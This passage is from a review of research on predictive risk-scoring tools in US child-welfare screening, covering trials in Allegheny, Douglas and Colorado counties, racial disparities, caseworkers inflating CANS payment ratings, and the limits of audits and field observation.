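De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether staff had coped with the fault because they had learned to screen before there was a score. Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) tested this in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, using 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. (Hao-Fei Cheng, who led the study of racial gaps, is a different researcher.) They divided the county's 76 screeners into 11 seniors, who had handled at least 300 referrals both before and after the AFST arrived; 16 juniors, who had started later; and 49 temporary staff.

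Their main model estimates the chance that a referral led to an investigation. Leaving out the controls for the details of the case, the month and the supervisor, the part that compares juniors with seniors is:

chance = constant + 0.0078 × score − 0.0995 × junior + 0.0031 × junior × score

For senior screeners, each additional point of score went with a 0.8 percentage point higher chance of an investigation. For junior screeners, the increase was 1.1 percentage points. At a score of 13, which is about average, a referral screened by a junior was roughly 6 percentage points less likely to lead to an investigation than a similar one screened by a senior.

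Juniors' decisions followed the score slightly more closely, which is consistent with people without earlier experience relying on it more. But the temporary staff, who used the tool least, did not differ significantly from the seniors. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complicated cases to experienced screeners. If the complications were not recorded in the data, this could explain why seniors' referrals led to more investigations.

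Screeners' experience made no detectable difference when the score was wrong. Among referrals without a mandatory label, and with the same controls, a score that was too low was associated with a rise of about 14 or 15 percentage points in the chance of an investigation for all three groups. The junior screeners had never worked without the AFST and did just as well as the senior ones, so screeners evidently did not need to have learned the job before the tool existed to work around a bad score. They may have relied on the records, which everyone could still open.

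Cheng and Chouldechova also found that, during the faulty period, referrals of Black children were 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than referrals of white children with the same displayed score. Almost all of this apparent bias disappeared once they accounted for the fault, because displayed scores had been too high more often for white children than for Black children. In 2019, after the county had fixed the fault, the gap at a given score was 5.5 percentage points. It fell to under one point after adjustment for the month, the supervisor and details of the referral, such as the allegations and the number of children.

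This is compatible with the 7-point gap in the other study's corrected data, which measures how many more Black children faced an investigation. Cheng and Chouldechova asked whether staff treated similar referrals differently. If neighbors and teachers report Black families more readily or describe the same behavior in harsher terms, adjusting for the allegations would hide that bias.

Seniority is a poor measure of growing distrust. The senior screeners differed from the juniors mainly in having worked without the AFST, not in having been disappointed by it more often, and the model averages each group's decisions over three years. A researcher could use the same records for a better test by following each screener month by month to see whether their decisions moved away from the score, and whether this happened faster after a run of badly wrong scores. But as with Bosk's experienced workers,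 such a change could also reflect screeners' growing confidence in their own judgment.

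## Field experiments on giving workers a risk score

Screening teams in Douglas County seldom changed a decision after seeing the score. If workers generally treat scores this way, giving them one should make little difference to children. Researchers can test this with a field experiment in which they make the score available for some families, withhold it for others, and compare what happens. If they assign families to the two groups at random, a later difference between the groups is probably an effect of the score.

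### A Colorado trial that counted hospital visits

The best evidence that a score can help children comes from *Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties and covered 4,681 children. The county's model was similar to Douglas County's and also predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years.

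Screening teams, mostly of four to six workers, heard the report read aloud and then opened the tool. The tool displayed every child's score for a randomly chosen group of families and no scores for the rest, for whom the team wrote "No Score" in its notes. The researchers assigned mothers rather than single reports to the groups, so families who were reported again stayed in the same group.

Grimon and Mills then looked at statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each report. As a measure of harm, hospital visits have a great advantage over removals or new reports, because they don't result from the agency's own decisions. Children in the group without scores averaged 0.166 hospital visits for injuries. Access to the score lowered this by 0.034, or 21 percent. (An earlier version of the paper reported a 29 percent fall.) The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, running from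 a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of 2 percent.

The researchers also combined six kinds of visit, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. It fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Children whom the county removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than the others, a difference about nine times the average benefit. All six components moved in the right direction. The researchers had chosen the components in advance but not the method of combining them, and a result this close to the usual significance threshold could easily have missed it under another method. One alternative count of visits gave p = 0.100.

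The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which developed the Colorado tools, supplied the scores and the record of each family's group. A coding error by the county's partner made the group assignment of a few families depend on the number of siblings, and the researchers adjusted for this. Neither is a strong reason to doubt the result, since the hospital data came from elsewhere.

### What the teams did with the score

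Teams wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one, but they did not follow it. They investigated high-scoring children about as often as low-scoring ones, whether or not they could see the score. The total number of investigations did not rise with the score either.

Teams that could see the score still seem to have chosen better which children to investigate. Among the children whom teams screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the team could see the score, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. The agency investigated none of these children, so the difference suggests that teams with the score were better at recognizing families they could leave alone. Investigators, who did not see the score, also found injuries on about 11 percent of the children sent to them by teams with access, compared with 6 percent of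 those sent by teams without it.

The score could improve decisions even when teams did not follow it. The model used only the family's history, and a high score was not always a good reason for another visit. The agency had already investigated 30 percent of the highest-scoring children within the past year. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a long record, which left them more attention for information the model did not have.

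In the case of the seven-year-old who is alone at night, the team can infer from a low score that his family has little history with the agency, which may prompt someone to ask what has changed recently and who has custody. The teams' notes give some support to this account. Teams with access to the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" and "prior" (p = 0.039). The benefit to children was also concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

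Counting keywords is a crude measure of attention, and the researchers accept that any reminder of a family's history might have worked as well as the score. For 11 percent of the children assigned to the score, workers tried to open it and found it unavailable. These children did about as well as those in the group without scores, so trying to check the score probably didn't help by itself.

The effect on Black children is less certain, because the sample included only 170 of them. When teams didn't see the scores, they investigated Black children in the lower half of predicted risk 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. When teams saw the scores, the two rates were about the same. Some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children, so a single decision could move a rate by four points. Across all risk levels, the estimated fall in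 investigations of Black children was 13 points, which is also imprecise. Showing teams the score may well have reduced unnecessary investigations of Black families, but we shouldn't expect it to eliminate a 60-point gap elsewhere.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favored the model, this would have done no better than workers who used both the score and their own judgment. It would also have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers carried out without a score.

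### Trials in Douglas County and Northampton County

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) analyzed screening decisions across the whole Douglas County trial, not only in the recorded meetings they studied with Eiermann and colleagues. Teams with access to the DCDA investigated slightly more of the high-risk cases but did not screen out more of the low-risk ones.

The three researchers were evaluating a tool that the Centre for Social Data Analytics had developed. Their design is better suited to studying decisions than children's later lives. The county randomized teams by day, so a team without a score might review a family in March, and a team with one might review the same family in May. Over time, more and more families in the comparison group would have had a score at some point, making any benefit to children harder to detect. Grimon and Mills avoided this by keeping each family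 in one group.

In a newer trial, workers responded much more directly to the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) covers 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors decided which cases needed closer scrutiny, and for a randomly selected group of cases, they received a score along with the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. It also led to fewer later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

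The fall in later reports is encouraging but ambiguous. A child in foster care is no longer at home, where a neighbor might see a problem and report it, so more placements could reduce reports even if some of those placements were unnecessary. Hospital records would be a useful check, although moving some children would affect those records too.

### Effects that faded

Trials of about a year may end while a tool is still new to workers. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, followed a large county in the western United States for almost two years after it introduced a risk model in December 2021. The county's software could display the score in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones, so the researchers could compare the two without setting up an experiment.

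In the reported results, access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some other families from a formal investigation to a gentler assessment. With all statistical controls included, teams that used the score were about 9 percentage points less likely to investigate a low-risk referral. There was no similar effect for high-risk referrals. The effects were concentrated in the early months and then weakened.

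This evidence is much weaker than evidence from a randomized trial. The paper's abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch. But the researchers write in their discussion of limitations that they could not use this design, because unreliable timestamps kept them from reliably telling morning from afternoon sessions before the launch. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, but the two sessions received somewhat different kinds of report.

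The results also depend on which referrals are included. Among 12,243 observations after the launch, teams that used the score investigated more often (46 percent) than teams that did not (39 percent). In the smaller sample behind the main estimates, using the score was associated with an investigation rate 6.3 percentage points lower. The paper does not report separate results for early and late months, so readers cannot judge how large the fading was or whether chance could explain it.

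If the effects did fade, distrust is one possible reason. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that screeners may have come to disregard the score, that they may have learned from it and no longer needed it, or that the model may have become less accurate as reporting patterns changed after the pandemic. Recorded use of the tool rose over the period, which makes a simple loss of interest seem unlikely, though screeners may have opened the score without considering it.

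Caseworkers may also have learned from the scores they saw. They signed up for sessions according to their own schedules, so the same person could see scores one morning and work without them on another afternoon. Their decisions without scores would then gradually come to resemble their decisions with them, and the measured effect would shrink even though the tool's influence had grown.

Vaithianathan, of the Centre for Social Data Analytics, helped develop models of this kind, so she had no obvious interest in finding that the effects were small and short-lived. The paper's recommendations are more favorable to the tool than its findings. It suggests that agencies consider stronger measures, such as investigating high-scoring families by default unless a team gives reasons not to. Allegheny County already had a similar rule, which was one of the things its screeners resented.

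### Racial gaps before and after the AFST

Allegheny County introduced the AFST for the whole screening office at once in August 2016, so there was no comparison group of screeners without it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) therefore compares decisions before and after that date. It uses 79,725 referrals from 2010 to September 2019, all of a type the county may screen out.

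A plain before-and-after comparison would confuse the tool's effect with anything else that changed in those years. The researchers therefore asked whether the rate of investigation changed differently for referrals involving Black children and those involving only white children or white children and others who were not Black:

change in gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

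In the simplest analysis, the rate fell by 4.0 percentage points for referrals involving Black children and by 0.7 points for other referrals, so the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, from 10.9. The 95 percent confidence interval for the narrowing is about 1.9 to 4.7 points. Controlling for the allegations, the reporter and the children's ages gives a similar estimate of 2.8 points.

Subtracting one change from the other removes any trend that affected both groups equally, but not a trend that affected only one. For example, if the county had trained its screeners to recognize racial bias in the same year, the estimate would include the training's effect as well as the AFST's. Rittenhouse and colleagues know of no such change at the time, and the two groups' rates had followed similar trends before 2016. This makes the result credible, but less secure than randomization would.

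For removals within three months, the researchers could also make a comparison with reports that the county must always investigate, since the AFST could not affect how those were screened. The racial gap in removals narrowed by about 1.7 points, or roughly half, both with and without this comparison.

Both changes were concentrated among high-scoring referrals, which the county investigated by default. A default gives screeners less room to treat families with the same score differently, and decisions varied less between screeners after the tool was introduced. The default may therefore have contributed as much to the improvement as the score did.

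This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' finding that the score alone would have produced a wider gap than staff did, because a score can help staff be more even-handed than before and still do worse than them on its own. The size of the improvement is less settled. In Cheng and colleagues' corrected data, which counted children and ended in May 2018, the gap had barely narrowed since before the AFST. The later study covers more than a year of further decisions, including the period after the county replaced the first model.

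Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that children of both races benefited, because fewer investigations were unnecessary and fewer screened-out children later needed removal. They judged both outcomes by whether officials removed the child, which is also what the AFST predicts. This test would count any wrongful removals as successes. The researchers also have close ties to the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) lists Vaithianathan first among those who prepared the methodology report for the AFST, and Putnam-Hornstein has worked with her on validating it. An independent analysis of the same records would be useful.

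### Why the results differ

The studies asked different questions of tools that worked under different rules.

| Study | Comparison | Role of the score | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Random, by family | Optional information for a team | Less harm in hospital records; same number of investigations |
| Douglas County trial | Random, by team and day | Information for a team before its final decision | Slightly more investigations of high-risk cases |
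| Baron and colleagues | Random, by access to the score | Information for a supervisor | More placements and services at the highest risk; fewer later reports |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | Morning and afternoon sessions, not random | Optional information for a team | Fewer low-risk investigations, fading with time |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Before and after, by race | Default decision at high scores | Smaller racial gaps |

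The trials disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Grimon and Mills found no detectable effect on removals or new reports. Without hospital records, their trial might have seemed disappointing too. Nobody has published hospital results for the Douglas County trial that would show whether its small changes in decisions helped children.

Differences between the models are a less likely explanation within Colorado, because the tools there predicted the same outcome from similar records. The model in the study of fading effects had 460 inputs, the same number as Douglas County's, and its measured accuracy was almost identical to that of the model Grimon and Mills tested. The results probably depended more on how teams used the score, which families they saw and how researchers made the comparison.

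The benefits of giving workers a risk score may also fade over time, but the evidence conflicts. Grimon and Mills split the children in their study into four groups by date and found similar benefits in the first three. They found none in the last group, whose hospital records covered the shortest period. These results give little sign that the benefits faded within 17 months, though the estimates for each group are imprecise.

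### Different uses behind the same average

An average effect compares all the families for whom a score was available with all those for whom it was not. The first group includes families whose teams studied the score, glanced at it or never opened it. Suppose a county investigates 30 of every 100 reports, whether or not a score is available. The score might lead teams to drop ten needless investigations and add ten that children badly needed, but the overall rate would be the same as if everyone had ignored the tool.

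Even if the benefit is real, it does not show that workers trusted the score. One caseworker might believe a score of 17 and vote to investigate. Another might think the score was wrong, reread the family's file to prove it, notice a baby nobody had mentioned, and also vote to investigate. The trial would record the same benefit in both cases. The Douglas County teams spent longest on the scores that surprised them, so disputing a score could be one way it directs workers' attention.

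Allegheny County's narrower racial gap is hard to explain for the same reason. Some screeners may have reconsidered a family because of the score, while others may have followed the default to avoid writing another explanation for an override, and the county's records would show the same decision in both cases.

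## What field observation finds that an audit of one tool misses, and the reverse

Recorded ratings can be as hard to interpret as recorded decisions, because a true rating and a false one look alike once a caseworker has entered them.

### An invented example

Suppose 30 of an agency's 100 foster children have high needs. Staff score those 30 correctly, but they also raise the scores of 20 others whose foster parents might otherwise give up the placement, so the records show 50 children with high needs. Auditors recalculate each payment from the child's score and find that all 50 payments match the scores, but 20 of those scores, or 40 percent, overstate the child's needs.

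The scoring error then affects who gets therapy. Suppose every high score leads to a therapy referral and local therapists have 40 places. With honest scoring, all 30 children who need therapy would get it. But if 50 children are referred and nobody can tell which of them need therapy, each has an 80 percent chance of a place. On average, six children who need therapy go without it, while 16 who don't need it attend.

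Six months later, ten of the 30 children have recovered. If caseworkers keep those ten scores high to protect the payments, the records show no improvement. Suppose instead that they record the ten recoveries, and that another ten children have moved to foster homes paid a flat rate. Nobody gains from a high score there, so those children's scores fall too, although they haven't recovered. The records then show 20 recoveries, twice the real number.

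A developer also uses the original scores to train a model that predicts which children have high needs. Of the 100 children, 20 live with foster parents who bargain hard over pay. Six of these 20 (30 percent) have high needs, the same share as among the other children, but staff raised the scores of 12 more. The records therefore show high needs for 18 of the 20 (90 percent), compared with 32 of the other 80 (40 percent). The model learns to predict high needs wherever foster parents bargain hard. Testing it on more of the agency's records would seem to confirm this pattern, because staff produced those records in the same way.

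Researchers using different methods would learn different things about these 100 children:

| Method | What it would reveal | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the payment rule | The state paid all 50 high scores correctly | Whether the scores are true |
| Observation and interviews | Staff raise scores, and why | Whether they do it for five children or 40 |
| Log of edited scores | Which ratings changed after the payment appeared | Whether a change was an honest correction |
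| Independent reassessment | About 20 of the 50 high scores are too high | Who raised them, and why |
| Records linked across services | Which children took therapy places | Which of them needed therapy |
| Trial that separates pay from scores for some homes | How far pay raises scores | What else influences the scores |

The 40 percent is not an estimate for Wisconsin, where nobody has measured how many CANS scores staff changed.

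### What an audit of one tool leaves out

Auditors could catch much of the gaming that Wisconsin staff described. The most direct way is to have a clinician reassess a random sample of children without knowing the score or the payment. If the clinician reassessed 100 high scores and found 40 wrong, the estimated error rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Honest raters also disagree, so two clinicians should assess some of the same children to show how much disagreement is normal.

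Checking a log of edits would take less work. It would reveal a rating that went from 1 to 2 a few minutes after the system displayed a payment, but not one that an experienced caseworker had inflated from the start. Saxena and Guha mention that caseworkers generally score CANS on paper while talking to foster parents and enter the ratings in the computer later, so comparing the two versions would catch some of these cases. The scores themselves may also reveal inflation, because caseworkers who know which CANS items count toward the payment have a reason to raise only those. Of these checks, only the reassessment would catch a foster parent's exaggeration that the caseworker believed.

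A tool can also acquire a second use that its auditors don't know about. At the Wisconsin agency, staff who tracked children's progress relied on the same CANS ratings that set foster parents' pay. According to Saxena and Guha, the designers had always meant CANS to help agencies monitor results, so using it to track progress was not a mistake in itself. Computer logs could show who opens the scores, but someone would still have to ask those people how they use the scores.

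Few auditors look this far beyond the tool. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, started with 4,259 documents on AI auditing, many of them duplicates. They found only 58 that centred the audit on how a system's parts work together or how the system works with its surroundings. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one, and only about three dealt with public services. The search covered documents only up to November 2024.

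An audit of AST, the sex-trafficking checklist, could find that staff had referred every child who met the criteria, but it would not show that HART, the specialist team, was receiving more cases than it could handle. *Data Patching* (Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) describes a similar problem in Bangladesh, based on interviews with 41 people who had struggled to use one institution's records at another. Often both institutions had followed their own rules, so separate audits could miss the failure between them.

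Saxena and Guha call the harm to children who need HART's attention indirect and hard to measure. They argue that it is also hard to trace because an agency with several small tools has no single conspicuous system to blame. But the interviews showed where to look, and auditors could measure a good part of the harm by linking each referral to the date when HART first saw the child. If the children whom HART later judged to be in danger waited longer as referrals rose, that would be strong evidence of harm.

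Two tools may also conflict even when each works as designed. Suppose a team uses 7ei to plan a girl's trauma care, and her behavior gets worse when she starts therapy, as the agency's therapist said can happen. The team may regard this as a stage in her recovery, while someone who sees only her CANS score thinks the plan is failing.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups and Bommasani, 2023) studied all the models available for the same task together, using eleven datasets of text, images and speech. It found that some people were misclassified by every model, which testing one model at a time could not have shown. A child-protection agency could similarly match each child's CANS and 7ei scores by date and look for cases where one improved while the other got worse. However, it would have no correct answer to check the scores against.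 The data would show that the tools disagreed about a child, but someone who knew the child would have to explain why.

The case notes from the Wisconsin agency described much work that the ethnography had missed, such as driving children to visits. But other work leaves hardly any record. Saxena and colleagues explain in their study of the notes that the agency shares case information with judges, district attorneys and parents' lawyers, and a caseworker is unlikely to tell them that she spent an hour arguing with a foster father about money and then raised two ratings. Confidential time diaries, kept by a sample of caseworkers on a few random days, could measure this work, but they would give busy people another form to complete.

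Finally, staff may file a score without using it. Time stamps would reveal some of these cases, such as when an investigator in Bosk's study left the safety assessment until she was ready to close the case. They would not have helped in Douglas County, where teams opened the DCDA at the right time but seldom changed their decisions. A better check would be for each team to record its decision before opening the score and again afterwards. Douglas County's procedure already had these two stages, so this would have added little work there.

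Even this would miss any influence the score had before the team saw it. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams sometimes made a game of guessing the score. Reports that arrived after 5 p.m. could lack a score, and teams guessed at those too. A caseworker who expects a high score may already be arguing more cautiously, and only someone listening to the discussion could notice.

### What observers cannot see

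Observers see too few decisions to measure most racial disparities. In the corrected Allegheny data, staff screened in 50.2 percent of Black children and 43.1 percent of white children. The usual formula for the number of children needed in each group to detect such a gap is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 is the constant for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level. The formula gives about 770 children in each group, or more if many are siblings, since decisions about siblings are not independent. Kawakami and colleagues watched 21 decisions, too few to detect the gap, but their interviews were a good source of possible reasons for one.

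Observers also can't measure error rates, because workers can only describe the errors they notice. Allegheny's screeners worked with some miscalculated scores for more than two years without knowing it. They also seldom learn what happened to a child after they screened out a report. If the child was badly hurt a year later and went to a hospital in another county, the screener might remember the decision as a good one.

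Observation can be especially misleading about a tool's effect on children. In the *Better Together?* trial, in one Colorado county, children had fewer hospital visits for injuries when teams could see a risk score. Hospital records cover all the children and don't depend on anyone's memory. In Douglas County, another Colorado county with a similar model, a caseworker said of a surprising score that "it doesn't really actually change my mind necessarily." An observer who heard many such remarks could reasonably conclude that the score was useless. Staff can also be too confident that a tool works, as they were in Wisconsin about 7ei.

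Rare harms are easy to miss in a small sample. A mistake that affects one report in 1,000 has only about a 19 percent chance of appearing among 207 reports, the number in the Douglas County transcripts. Allegheny's screening unit made more than 80 decisions a day, so the same mistake would happen there roughly every two weeks. Auditors with several years of records could find it if they knew what to look for, and they often get the idea from a worker's story about one strange case.

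### Observer effects and prior views

People may behave differently when someone is watching. On one Douglas County recording, a caseworker asks whether the meeting is part of the research, and a colleague replies, "Yes, this is why they're watching us." The caseworkers did not know what questions the researchers would ask, so it was harder to adjust their behavior to suit the study. They could still have tried to look thorough by spending longer on a report than usual.

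In Wisconsin, Saxena attended meetings for so long that staff probably got used to being observed. But only one researcher was in the room, so there was no second set of notes to compare. Saxena and Guha write that after meetings, Saxena asked the team leaders about unclear points and wrote down their answers. This was a sensible way to avoid misunderstandings, but the leaders were supervisors or permanency consultants, and a new case manager might have explained the same events differently.

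Researchers' own views affect what they look for and how they describe it. The Wisconsin researchers sorted staff's remarks using a framework they had devised, and began their 2023 paper by arguing that public-sector algorithms were causing real harm. Several researchers on the other side had helped to build the models they evaluated. One remedy is for two groups with opposing expectations to agree on the categories in advance and code the same transcripts separately. This should happen while the data still exist. Eiermann and colleagues published their analysis code, but their agreement with the county forbids them to share the transcripts and requires them to destroy the data when the agreement ends.

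Researchers can also simplify findings when they repeat them. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) summarizes the field studies as showing that caseworkers know the tools' limitations and correct erroneous results, either by gaming the inputs or by overriding the recommendations. That describes some of the screeners in Allegheny County, but it is too generous to a Wisconsin caseworker who raised a score because a foster parent demanded $1,500, since the score may have been correct before the caseworker changed it.

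Generalizing from one agency is also risky. Saxena and Guha recommend similar studies elsewhere because child-welfare policy varies widely between states. The Wisconsin case shows that tying pay to a caseworker's ratings can corrupt those ratings, and this could easily happen in another state with the same rule. How often it happens would depend on the basic rate, the supply of foster homes and how closely anyone checked the ratings. Comparing states that tie CANS to pay with states that use it only for planning would be a good test.

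Audit results can also go out of date quickly. Since the Douglas County recordings were made, the county has updated its model, and its screening teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic. The proportion of reports it screened in also fell by 8 to 10 percent between 2020 and 2025. Auditors can easily repeat their calculations every year, but few researchers can spend another two years observing an agency's meetings.

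### A study that combines both

The recordings in the Douglas County research came from a randomized trial, so the researchers could hear what teams said about the scores and also estimate how access to the scores changed decisions. But they studied only one tool and could not follow individual caseworkers from one meeting to the next.

A study of cumulative distrust would need to do both at an agency with several tools. For an agency like Wisconsin's, it could collect the following:

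| Tool | What researchers would measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| CANS | Paper ratings, entered ratings and all edits; reassessment of a random sample by a clinician who does not know the score or the payment | At a child's first three assessments, with each reassessment within two weeks |
| AST | Signs marked, whether the team agreed with the referral, and HART's waiting time and conclusion; HART's review of some children below the cut-off | At each check, with follow-up after three and 12 months |
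| LPS | Separate ratings by two consultants before the team's discussion; the date of permanency, if any | At 5, 10 and 15 months, with the outcome at 24 months |
| 7ei | Scores, the team's plan and the court's decision | At each meeting and after each hearing |
| All four | Each caseworker's trust in each tool, and hours spent on it | On hiring, then every three months for two years |

Comparing a child's first and second CANS assessments would test the staff's belief that the first is scored more honestly. HART's review of children below the cut-off matters because following up only referred children would reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

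New caseworkers would answer the first questions about trust before they had used any of the tools or heard much from their colleagues. Researchers could then estimate:

trust in a tool = worker's starting trust in it + a × months in the job + b × disappointments with that tool + c × disappointments with the other tools

If b is negative, trust in a tool falls with each bad experience of it. If c is negative, the distrust spreads from one tool to another. If only a is negative, trust falls with time regardless of experience, perhaps because newcomers pick up their colleagues' opinions. A caseworker who already hates CANS may remember more bad experiences with it, so where they can, researchers should use records to count disappointments such as a dispute over a payment, a referral that the team opposed or a court decision against a 7ei plan. Difficult cases could both cause disappointments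 and wear caseworkers down in other ways, so it would help if supervisors assigned new cases at random among caseworkers with room for them.

The study should also include an experiment on foster payments. With the state's permission, researchers could randomly choose half the foster homes and guarantee their payments for a year, whatever the CANS ratings. Caseworkers would complete the form as usual. If scores were lower in the guaranteed homes but the clinicians found similar needs in both groups, the difference would show how much the payment rule inflates scores. Researchers could also compare placement moves and hospital visits for injuries between the groups to see whether the guarantee helped the children.

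That experiment would not show whether removing the link to pay restores trust, because the same caseworker might deal with both kinds of home. Researchers would have to randomize caseworkers instead. An agency with 900 families and about 20 cases per caseworker has roughly 45 caseworkers, enough to detect only a very large difference in trust (about 0.8 standard deviations). Detecting a difference half as large would take about 200 caseworkers, or five such agencies. Since most case managers leave within two years, the study would need to recruit even more and interview those who quit.

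Researchers would record a random sample of meetings and send an observer to a random half of them. If teams discussed the tools longer or changed fewer ratings when the observer was there, the difference would directly measure the observer's effect. After some meetings, the observer would ask caseworkers about particular decisions while they still remembered their reasons.

Caseworkers would need a firm promise that managers could not use the edit logs or interviews to punish them, because otherwise they would take more care to leave no trace. The clinicians would need a way to alert a child's team if they found a serious need that everyone had missed. The state would have to cooperate, since the Wisconsin agency could not download its own case data. If the state would pay for only one part of the study, the clinicians' reassessments would probably be the best choice, because they would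 replace the invented 40 percent with a measured figure.
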